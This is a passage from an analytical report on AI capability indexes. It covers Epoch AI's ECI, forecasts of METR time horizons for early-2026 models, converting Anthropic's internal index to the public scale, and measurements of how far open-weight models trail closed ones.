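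These changes have had little effect on older models. Ho and colleagues list estimates for 17 models, including both anchors, and the conversion formula puts those estimates on the ECI scale. For the other 15 models, the converted estimates differ from the September 2026 positions by 0.9 points on average and by at most 2.3, for Claude Opus 4. The two versions share a lot of data, so their agreement shows that the method is stable but doesn't show that it is right. Small gaps between models are less stable than the positions themselves. Claude Opus 4 was 2.4 points above o1-mini in the founding paper's estimates and is 6.4 points above it now.

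### Positions that move

Because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, a model's position can change even when nobody has retested it. A new benchmark, or a new model's scores on an old one, changes the estimated difficulties and slopes, which changes the position of every model with scores on the affected benchmarks.

Recent changes in frontier models' scores have been larger than most of the gaps between the top models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave them 169 and 166. GPT-6 Astra's score had risen three points, or two and a half months of progress at the usual pace, though the model itself had not changed. Its lead over Fable 5.1 had grown by only about one point. It is therefore better to measure the gap between two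 models with scores from the same day's index.

These are the leading scores for late 2026. The first comes from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that score. The others are from Mantell and Stewart.

| Model | ECI | Month of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | November |
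| GPT-6.2 Astra | about the same | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | October |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | October |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 168 | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | October |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | October |

The ranking of models whose scores differ by only a point or two means little. On 1 September, the top four models were within 1.4 points of one another, and each had an interval about six points wide.

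Fable 5.2's lead of five points over the October leaders is more substantial. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to data from 1 September, reaches 168 in the week of Fable 5.2's release, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. The model is at the upper edge of that interval, about five months ahead of the line. But the line and the model's score come from different versions of the index. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both rose by two or three points between those versions, and if a shift in the whole top of the scale caused this, Fable 5.2 is less far ahead of the trend than it appears.

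Even with the best weights, the choice of benchmarks can change which model leads. Epoch AI also fits separate indexes for some fields and scales them to match the general one, so a model that scores 170 in mathematics does as well in that field as a model with a general score of 170 would be expected to. When GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, Lee found that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A hand calculation using mostly coding benchmarks would have put Fable 5.1 ahead, which was correct for coding but not on the general index.

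Epoch AI said at launch that no value of the ECI corresponds to human performance or to artificial general intelligence. Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

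## Forecasting two February 2026 models from incomplete benchmark tables

The ECI handles missing scores by estimating how hard each benchmark is. In February 2026 a forecaster used the same method on two new models that had hardly any scores, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released on 5 February. The forecaster did not want to wait for METR's time horizon tests, which METR says typically take at least one to two weeks.

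The forecaster first asked followers on Twitter. Their average guess was 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, so they expected OpenAI to keep the lead it held with GPT-5.2.

### How the forecast worked

The forecaster took Epoch AI's data and added four benchmarks on which the newest models had results: SWE-Bench Pro, ARC-AGI-2, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at a computer's command line) and GDPval-AA (professional tasks from 44 occupations). They then refitted the ECI's equation to ten benchmarks that tested difficult reasoning or work as an agent, because they considered these closest to METR's tasks. They called the selection somewhat arbitrary.

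The second step turned capability into hours. Using eight models from 2025 that METR had already measured, the forecaster chose a and b to minimise

Σ w × (ln(time horizon) − a − b × capability)²

where the weight w was 1 plus the model's normalised capability. If the normalised values run from 0 to 1, the strongest model counts twice as much as the weakest. The forecaster wanted this because new models probably resemble recent models more than older ones. They fitted a second line in the same way for the 80% time horizon.

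The line matched GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 very well, but this is less impressive than it sounds because both were among the eight models used to fit it and had some of the largest weights. Anthropic's models had come out slightly below their predictions, and several of OpenAI's had come out above theirs.

### Four scores and three

Opus 4.6 had scores on four of the ten benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0, ARC-AGI-2, GDPval-AA and a version of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.3-Codex had three: Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro and the cybersecurity test Cybench. Neither met Epoch AI's minimum of four scores for the official index, which would not count Opus 4.6's Elo rating on GDPval-AA.

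Terminal-Bench 2.0 was the only benchmark in common, and there GPT-5.3-Codex led by 65% to 63%. Even this small lead depended on the software around the models:

| Source of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' own announcements | 65.4% | 77.3% |
| The forecaster's figures, same software for both | 63% | 65% |
| Google's table, same software for both | 65.4% | 64.7% |

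The 77.3% comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself during training and deployment* compared it with Anthropic's figure and reported a lead of 12 percentage points. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) has Opus 4.6 slightly ahead when both models use the same software. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the two-point gap is less than two tasks, and this one direct comparison is effectively a tie.

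The two models had a second benchmark in common, OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well models operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. Anthropic reported 72.7% for Opus 4.6 and OpenAI reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster left OSWorld out for the newest models because they could not tell which published scores came from the original test and which from the verified version. This was a careful decision, but it removed half of the direct evidence, the half that favoured Opus.

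ARC-AGI-2 therefore determined the result. Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% on it, against 37.6% for Opus 4.5. ARC-AGI-2 had the highest fitted difficulty of the ten benchmarks, so a high score on it implied a very high capability. GPT-5.3-Codex had no ARC-AGI-2 score. The first forecast therefore put GPT-5.3-Codex about where the followers had put it and Opus 4.6 much higher.

The forecaster did not believe this result, because developers have a reputation for publishing the results that suit them. Anthropic had published a score for ARC-AGI-2 but not for SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI had announced its model almost immediately after Anthropic's and could have chosen benchmarks on which it expected to win. For these reasons, and because earlier Anthropic models had fallen short of their predictions, the forecaster lowered both estimates and moved them closer together, to perhaps 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25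 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### A third model reverses the order

On 19 February Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long table of scores. It scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its SWE-Bench Pro score was less remarkable, at 54.2% in Donahue's later list. The forecaster added the new model and refitted everything the next day. GPT-5.3-Codex was now slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither had a new score, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led both by a wide margin at 11 hours.

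The reversal follows from the equation. Each score places a model at

implied capability = difficulty + logit(score) / slope

and the model's position is roughly an average of these values. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro. Suppose the first falls by 10 points, the second rises by 6, and every benchmark counts equally. Opus 4.6 has four scores, one of them on ARC-AGI-2, so it falls by 10/4 = 2.5 points. GPT-5.3-Codex has three, one of them on SWE-Bench Pro, so it rises by 6/3 = 2 points. Together these changes would wipe out a lead of up to 4.5 points. With 20 scores each, the same changes would move the two models by only 0.5 and 0.3 points. (The real refit also moved the eight older models, and with them the line that converts capability to hours.)

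There was good reason to prefer the second fit. Few models had done well on ARC-AGI-2 before, so the first fit had probably overestimated its difficulty. But Gemini 3.1 Pro may instead have been better at these puzzles than at other tasks. A method that gives each model one number has trouble distinguishing these explanations, and here one new model was enough to change the benchmark's estimated difficulty.

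### Why scores go missing

The fit leaves missing scores out of the calculation, which is correct if whether a score is missing has nothing to do with its value. If bad scores are more likely to be missing, the remaining scores make the model look better than it is. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*. Launch tables are likely to have this problem because developers see their results before they decide what to publish.

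The missing SWE-Bench Pro score for Opus 4.6 fits the suspicion. Donahue's April list gives it as 53.4%, below the scores OpenAI had published for GPT-5.3-Codex (56.8%) and the older GPT-5.2 (55.6%). Differences in software could account for a gap of two or three points, but Anthropic would still not have been keen to print the lower score beside its rival's.

But a missing score doesn't always mean a bad result. OpenAI had not yet made GPT-5.3-Codex available through its API, which made independent testing difficult, and Google's table has dashes for it on ARC-AGI-2, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic left out one part of a customer-service benchmark because the test had loopholes. On MCP-Atlas, a test of how well models use software tools, it reported 59.5% for Opus 4.6, worse than Opus 4.5's 62.3%, although a different setting had produced 62.7%. It said it did this "to avoid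 cherry-picking". *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* credits Google with not holding back the benchmarks on which Opus 4.6 won, and the forecaster trusted Google's numbers a little more for the same reason.

An invented example shows how much a missing score can change a model's estimate. Three benchmarks have difficulties of 140, 150 and 160, and each has a slope of 0.1. Models X and Y are equally capable overall, but Y's ability varies more from benchmark to benchmark.

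| Model | Easy benchmark | Middle benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| Y | 73% | 60% | 20% | 51% |

If Y's developer leaves out the hard benchmark, Y's average rises from 51% to 66.5% and its lead over X grows from 1 point to 16.5, even though Y has not improved at anything. This happens mainly because all models score low on hard benchmarks, so omitting one could raise the average of even a model that did well on it.

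Comparing the models only on their shared set, as the basic method requires, removes most of this advantage. X averages 61.5% on the two remaining benchmarks, so Y leads by 5 points. Adjusting for difficulty, as the ECI does, removes the general advantage of omitting hard benchmarks. Averaging the capabilities implied by the scores puts both models at 150 with all of Y's results, but puts Y at 152 with only its two published results, because its score on the hard benchmark was low even for a model of its strength. Reweighting the published scores cannot recover that information.

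The real launch tables show the effect on a larger scale. GPT-5.3-Codex gained an average of 10.0 percentage points over GPT-5.2 across the six benchmarks in OpenAI's table. Opus 4.6 gained an average of 5.1 points over Opus 4.5 across the eleven results in Anthropic's, and more than half of the total gain came from ARC-AGI-2. A forecaster who averaged these scores would have concluded that OpenAI's improvement was about twice as large as Anthropic's. METR's tests later showed no improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex, while the time horizon of Opus 4.6 was more than double that of Opus 4.5. The two averages are not really comparable because each developer chose its own benchmarks.

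Epoch AI counters cherry-picking by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. This works well for a model that has been available for a few months, but it does little for a forecast made in the first two weeks, when most of the scores come from the developer. The bias also doesn't cancel out when a new model is compared with older ones because, as the forecaster noted, the older models' scores more often come from independent testers.

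Few measurements of the bias exist. Donahue compared 180 pairs of scores and found a gap of about 1.1 points between developers' scores and outside ones, with a 95% interval of 0.58 to 1.74. This gap captures the effect of favourable testing conditions, but the comparison excludes benchmarks that developers chose not to report. The bias from selective reporting could therefore be much larger than one point.

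### What METR measured

METR published its results for both models on 20 February, the same day the forecaster added Gemini 3.1 Pro. *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) recorded them as 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty on steep curves had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow, which inflated the 50% time horizons of strong models. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 12.0 hours and the estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex to 5.8.

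| Estimate | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll of followers | 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| First forecast | far above the poll | close to the poll | Opus 4.6 |
| Forecaster's own guess | 8.7 hours | 8.25 hours | Opus 4.6 |
| Forecast with Gemini 3.1 Pro | under 11 hours | slightly above Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| METR, 20 February | 14.5 hours | 6.5 hours | Opus 4.6 |
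| METR, corrected | 12.0 hours | 5.8 hours | Opus 4.6 |

The first forecast correctly put Opus 4.6 far ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex. Distrusting the ARC-AGI-2 score seemed sensible but made the forecaster's estimate for Opus worse, and a fuller set of data put the models in the wrong order. Compared with the corrected results, the personal guess was 28% too low for Opus 4.6 and 42% too high for GPT-5.3-Codex, while the poll of followers was 34% too low and 50% too high. The followers were not alone in underestimating AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR staff member looked back after a month at forecasts for the whole of 2026 and found those for software engineering much too conservative.

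One pair of models is too little evidence to conclude that ARC-AGI-2 predicts time horizons. Any benchmark that happened to favour Opus 4.6 would look predictive here, including OSWorld-Verified.

The measurement is also too imprecise to settle much. METR's 95% interval is 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and 3.2 to 14.3 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, so every number in the poll and the personal guess lies inside the relevant interval. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that these additions left its task suite nearly saturated. A METR researcher, replying to a critique of the wide intervals titled *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, agreed that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what the suite could measure accurately. The researcher added that differences between models are generally still significant, because much of the uncertainty comes from tasks that all the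 models share.

Even so, the size of the lead depends on a few tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, five of which are in the suite. Opus 4.5 had failed one of them every time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. The followers' guess of 7.9 hours is only 10% higher than the recalculated 7 hours 11 minutes.

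Other reasonable choices also lower the estimate. METR's estimates of how long its tasks take people are rough, and the longest ones are disproportionately likely to be too high. Correcting for this could reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by a further 25–40%, though METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

More scores would have improved the forecast only partly. Donahue's April fit used 26 published scores for Opus 4.6, though still only five for GPT-5.3-Codex, and its data included METR's result for Opus 4.6. It still gave Opus about 9 hours, a quarter below the measured 12. The same line gives GPT-5.3-Codex a little over 7 hours, so the benchmarks put Opus 4.6 ahead by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 2.1 in METR's headline figures. Donahue suggests that Anthropic may have optimised Opus 4.6 specifically for working on its own, a strength that an average over general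 benchmarks would mostly miss.

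## Converting Anthropic's internal index to the public scale

Anthropic has fewer missing scores than an outside forecaster because it tests its models on many unpublished benchmarks. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used those results to place the model on an internal index that extends Epoch AI's implementation of the ECI. Mythos Preview had no position on the public ECI, so people outside the company tried to convert its internal score to the public scale.

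Anthropic at first called its index the ECI, like the public one, which made converting between the two look easier than it was. A day later it renamed its index "Anthropic ECI", or AECI, to avoid confusion with the public leaderboard.

### How the internal index differs

The AECI uses the same equation as the ECI. Anthropic fitted it to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Each model's position is estimated from far fewer tests. By Anthropic's counts, it used 25 evaluations for the early launches, 11 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 67 for Claude Mythos 5.

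The public and internal halves of the data barely overlap, so their alignment depends on the few models and benchmarks they share. If those shared results make the internal benchmarks look 2 points harder than they are, every model that depends on internal tests moves up by about 2 points, and adding a hundred more internal tests would not correct the error. For this reason, Anthropic warned that its scores are not directly comparable with public ones.

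Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so it scored on the flat upper part of their curves and its position is uncertain. In June Anthropic put its best version of Mythos Preview at 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. The interval spans nearly six months of progress at Anthropic's usual pace and extends further above the estimate than below it.

Anthropic gets these intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The intervals show how much the result depends on any one part of Anthropic's collection, but not what a different collection would have given. Anthropic called the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

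### A bend of 1.86 or 4.28

Anthropic wanted to know whether its progress had sped up. It drew a trend through those of its models that had set a new record, allowed the line to bend at one model, and calculated

slope ratio = points per year after the bend ÷ points per year before it

It tried placing the bend at three models. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate of progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

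Both ratios measure the same jump over different lengths of time. Opus 4.5 came out 134 days before Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.6 only 61 days before. With Opus 4.6, the steep part of the trend covers only one new model and two months, so the second ratio depends heavily on the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 30 days later with the same score, that ratio would have been about 2.9.

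Anthropic also repeated the fit at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break from the trend when it first appears. It concluded that Mythos Preview was probably above the old trend, that the size of the bend varied a lot with the data and the method, and that nobody yet knew whether the faster pace would last.

### About 161, with two readings

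The writer Ramez Naam put Mythos Preview on the public scale by using models that had a position on both scales. The conversion is a straight line:

public score = a + b × internal score

Two shared models are enough to determine a and b, and with more than two, one can fit the line to all of them. The calculation is the same as the one with a reference model and an older model, except that the input is an index value instead of a set of benchmark scores.

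The result was about 161. Epoch AI has since fitted a trend line to frontier models, which gives an expected score of 159.6 for the week of the announcement, with a 90% prediction interval from 156.7 to 164.2. The result is about five weeks ahead of that line, so people considered Mythos Preview on trend.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compared this with Anthropic's own chart, on which Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess was that the indexes test different things, with Anthropic's probably containing more coding and agentic tasks, while progress at the top of the public ECI comes more from mathematics. Todd gave Anthropic's index more weight because he considered agentic skills more important for any feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

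A reader replied that both readings came from the same data, since Naam had started from Anthropic's figures. This objection is strong because a straight-line conversion stretches or shifts all models' scores in the same way, so it can't move a model that is far above Anthropic's trend onto it. The different mix of benchmarks could make the converted number wrong, but it can't explain why the same data led to two conclusions.

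### The wrong Sonnet

The figure of 161 was also a little too high. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and an improved one in October. Epoch AI fixes the June model at 130, but according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic's April chart fixed the October model at that value by mistake.

The capabilities in the founding paper of the ECI show the effect. They are 1.81 for the June Sonnet, 1.97 for the October one and 2.65 for GPT-5, which the ECI fixes at 150. A model with a capability of 3.0 should get

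130 + 20 × (3.0 − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81) = 158.3

but with the wrong Sonnet it gets

130 + 20 × (3.0 − 1.97) / (2.65 − 1.97) = 160.3

The mistake fits the 20 points between the anchors into a smaller range of capability, so every model's distance from GPT-5 grows by 24%. Models above GPT-5 come out too high and models below it too low. The error is largest for the oldest models. For example, Claude 3 Opus would score about 121 instead of its public 126.5. One commentator noticed that most models in Naam's chart matched their public scores but Claude 3 Opus did not. An incomplete correction of this mistake may be the reason.

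This conversion assumes that GPT-5 was the second anchor, which Anthropic has not clearly stated. In the caption of the July chart in its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic fixes the June 2024 Sonnet at 130 and names no other anchor. But the change in its trend suggests a second anchor near the top of the scale. When Anthropic corrected the scale in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the slope of the trend through Opus 4.6 fell from 15.7 points a year to 13.6. If Anthropic had kept the size of a point and only attached 130 to the wrong model, all its scores would have been about 4 points too low, but the correction would not have changed the slope. With GPT-5 as the second anchor and the founding paper's capabilities, the slope should have fallen to about 12.7, which is close given that Anthropic also updates its data between cards.

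Mythos Preview was at about 161 on the uncorrected chart, judging by eye. Shrinking its distance from GPT-5 accordingly gives 158.9, or 158.6 using Epoch AI's September positions for the two Sonnets. The October Sonnet's interval on the public index is wide, from 129.9 to 138.7, so the size of the correction is uncertain. But Anthropic's later figures for Mythos Preview, 158.3 in May and 158.9 in June, agree well with the corrected estimates.

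The mistake did not affect the acceleration that Anthropic reported. Stretching a scale multiplies the slopes before and after the bend by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A gain measured in months of Anthropic's own progress also stays the same. The wrong anchor matters only when comparing an internal number with a public one.

### Anthropic's trend and the frontier's trend

The two readings differ because they use different trends. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, whereas the public trend runs through the record-setting models from any company. Claude models had been below that line for some time.

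The table compares Anthropic's corrected scores with Epoch AI's data from 1 September. The internal scores for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview come from the May system card, in which Anthropic recalculated all three on the same 11 evaluations. Epoch AI lists no Mythos model, so the Mythos 5 row uses the public score of Claude Fable 5, which has the same trained parameters but redirects some cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model.

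| Model | Announced | Internal index | Public ECI | Public trend line that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | – | 150.0 | 154.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | – | 155.0 | 157.1 |
| Mythos Preview | 7 Apr 2026 | 158.3 | – | 159.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 154.1 | 155.9 | 159.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 155.5 | 157.7 | 161.5 |
| Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 161.3 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
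| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 162.1 | 161.6 | 163.7 |

Opus 4.5 was about four months behind the public line and Opus 4.6 about two, so a jump of several months for Anthropic took it roughly to where the line already was. On this evidence, both readings were correct. Todd had listed as one possibility that Anthropic was lagging and had simply caught up.

Four models now have scores on both scales, so a better conversion is possible than in April. A straight line fitted to their scores comes within 0.8 points of each. It places Mythos Preview at 159.5 using the May score, or 159.9 using the June one, and the trend line is at 159.5. The fit rests on only four points from three different system cards, but the result is not far from 161 and is also on trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 sixteen days after Mythos Preview's announcement.

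The same comparison gives some evidence on whether Anthropic inflates its models' internal scores by tuning them to its own tests. If it does, Claude models should score higher on the internal index than on the public one. Three of the four score lower, and Opus 5 scores only half a point higher. This doesn't rule out inflation, because developers also know the public benchmarks and tuning may have raised those scores too, but it suggests that the internal index wasn't inflating Claude scores by several points.

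### Did the acceleration continue?

Todd offered four explanations for the jump:

- a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals;
- an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not repeat every few months;
- general skills at long tasks, which would keep speeding up progress on agentic benchmarks;
- AI that made Anthropic's researchers much faster.

Todd found the first two explanations the most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large and supported the compute explanation.

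Anthropic rejected the last explanation. After interviewing the people involved, it traced the gains to human research, done without much help from the weaker models of the time. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the productivity gain was nearer 1.6 times, which by Todd's account would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. Outsiders can't check the interviews, as Anthropic conceded, so the later models are better evidence.

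Opus 4.7 came nine days after Mythos Preview. Anthropic placed it 1.0 point above the trend through Opus 4.6, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. The blogger Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, concluded that Mythos Preview's lead came from its extra size, and argued that comparing Claude models with one another is the right way to measure it. Opus 4.7's gain over Opus 4.6 on the public scale was also small, at 0.95 points in the September data. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a newer snapshot, scores both models about a point higher, and the gap is still one point. But Opus 4.7's score is weak evidence of whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research, because staff had only been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February.

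Mythos 5 is a better test because it set a new record on the internal index. It scored 161.3 in June, 2.4 points above Mythos Preview's score 63 days earlier. That is a pace of 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old slope. Anthropic concluded that the trend had shifted upwards once and then continued at its earlier rate, which is inconsistent with gains that compound from one model to the next.

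The conclusion holds only for the steepest slope. If progress had continued at 4.28 times the old pace, Mythos 5 would have scored about 169, well above its 95% interval of 157.3 to 165.4. At 1.86 times the old pace, it would have scored about 163, which is inside the interval. METR ran a pre-release version on 38 of its hardest software tasks and called the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but it could not put an upper limit on the model's ability.

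Opus 5 then scored 162.1 in July, making it the first Opus model above Anthropic's old trend line. It was statistically level with Mythos 5, so Anthropic did not count it as a further acceleration. Its score does weaken the idea that the Mythos models were above the trend only because of their size. Whether progress has accelerated is also an open question again on the public scale, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored above Epoch AI's trend line in November.

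### Time horizons

METR's time horizons could have been an independent check. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* converted the internal index into hours with the same kind of line that Ho and colleagues used. The R² was above 0.99 for the 50% horizon. The paper predicted that Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours. METR's longest task takes 30 hours, so only the 80% figure was testable, and Todd called it a key thing to watch.

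METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, a little over half the prediction. METR had tested only the early version, while Anthropic's score was for the launch version, so the result was weaker evidence than some people thought that the jump was smaller than Anthropic's index had implied. The prediction was also not very stable. It fell from 5.5 hours to 4.6 when *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* repeated the calculation with the May scores.

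Even the early version supports the reading of a jump. Todd gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about one hour, so the early Mythos Preview had roughly tripled it. At METR's recent pace of one doubling every 4.3 months, a tripling takes about seven months. (That pace is for the 50% horizon, and Todd's figure is rounded.)

### The cyber index

The clearest later evidence of a jump comes from cybersecurity, where the difference between the two versions of the model also matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, the launch version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

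Many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal, partly because some published tests used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Other tests used benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated, such as Cybench and CyberGym, and the gap only became visible on newer, harder ones. Epoch AI also rescaled two benchmarks to their estimated maximum scores. It used 95% for CyberGym and 65% for ExploitGym, a set of 898 real software flaws, many of which don't allow a full attack. Any maximum of 50% or more for ExploitGym gave similar results.

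This index measures cybersecurity ability on a scale comparable to the general ECI's. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 cyber benchmarks in the version it now maintains and refitted everything together. Because Epoch AI scales every field's index to match the general one, the cyber index can't show whether AI is improving faster at hacking than at other things, though it can show a single model moving ahead of the trend. Being seven months ahead in cybersecurity is compatible with being on trend in general, and it fits Todd's guess that the model's gains were concentrated in agentic work.

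The jump was narrower still within cybersecurity. The benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, and Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but part of the rise may reflect more searching, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits.

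## Three measurements of how far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI's trend line follows the strongest models, nearly all of which are closed, meaning that developers sell access to them without releasing the trained parameters. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, reach the same scores later. Three analyses from 2026 measured this delay, and their estimates differ by a factor of two or more.

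In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each new era of AI, most recently to about five months. An independent study of 17 benchmarks, posted online in the spring and called the threshold study here, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, whose tasks outsiders can't see, and 4 to 6 months on public ones. In May, Epoch AI found a lag of four months, or six under a stricter rule for deciding when two models match.

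### Scaling each benchmark to the best result

Cloutier and colleagues think it is a mistake to use one set of benchmarks for all models, because each benchmark stops being useful once it saturates. They split the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and chose four benchmarks for each. The benchmarks for the first era are school mathematics, short programming problems, general-knowledge questions and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Those for the current era test software engineering, web research and office work.

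Within an era, they scale every score to the best result that any model achieved on that benchmark:

scaled score = 100 × model's score / best score

A model's composite is the plain average of its four scaled scores. Scaling keeps benchmarks with low scores from counting less than those with high scores. But the reference for scaling is the best score, which changes whenever a model beats it. In this invented example, two models have scores on two benchmarks, and then a third sets a new record on both.

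| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Composite before the new model | Composite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 20% | 83.3 | 63.7 |
| Q | 60% | 30% | 87.5 | 60.3 |
| New model | 85% | 60% | – | 100 |

Adding the new model moved P ahead of Q, although nobody retested either of them. The new model doubled the record on benchmark 2, where Q was ahead of P, so each point on that benchmark now counts half as much.

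News reports often use the same scaling on a single leaderboard. The headline of Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* comes from an analyst's comparison of two LiveBench scores, 81.1 for a DeepSeek model and 83.4 for an Anthropic model. Anthropic's model scores about 3% higher and makes 12% fewer errors, but neither figure measures how many months separate the two models.

Cloutier and colleagues give GPT-3.5 Turbo a composite of 75.7 and Llama-2-70B, the first open model to approach the frontier, a composite of 39.9. The gap at the start of the first era was therefore 35.8 points. At the start of the reasoning era, DeepSeek's open model R1 was 12.1 points behind. Each era has its own benchmarks and records, so the two gaps are not in the same unit.

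Their main result is that open models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, nearly 17 months after OpenAI began selling access to that model in March 2023. In the reasoning era, an updated R1 closed the gap after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

Three eras give only two ratios, and the second depends on which model starts the era. Cloutier and colleagues start with Opus 4.5 because experts credit it with making agents reliable, but GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, scored higher on their benchmarks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, down a little over a quarter from 8.5 months.

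Closed frontier models also came out more often over the three eras, at average intervals of 213, 120 and then 51 days, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives lags of about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. Open models now catch up with a given closed model sooner, but at least as many frontier releases come out in the meantime as before.

The lag is also measured from a model's release, not from when its developer finishes training it. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the delay between the two is not new, in reply to the possible objection that longer safety testing at OpenAI and Anthropic now makes open models look closer than they are. OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it, and Cloutier and colleagues assume a delay of 114 days for Fable 5. Both delays are long compared with a lag of five months, so any of these estimates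 would be much larger if measured from the end of training.

### Dating each score

The threshold study examines each benchmark separately instead of using a composite. It sets a series of score thresholds on each one, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each threshold, it counts the months between the releases of the first closed model and the first open model to reach it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so every threshold that these two models reached first gives a lag of 4.3 months. The result is based on about 110 such pairs.

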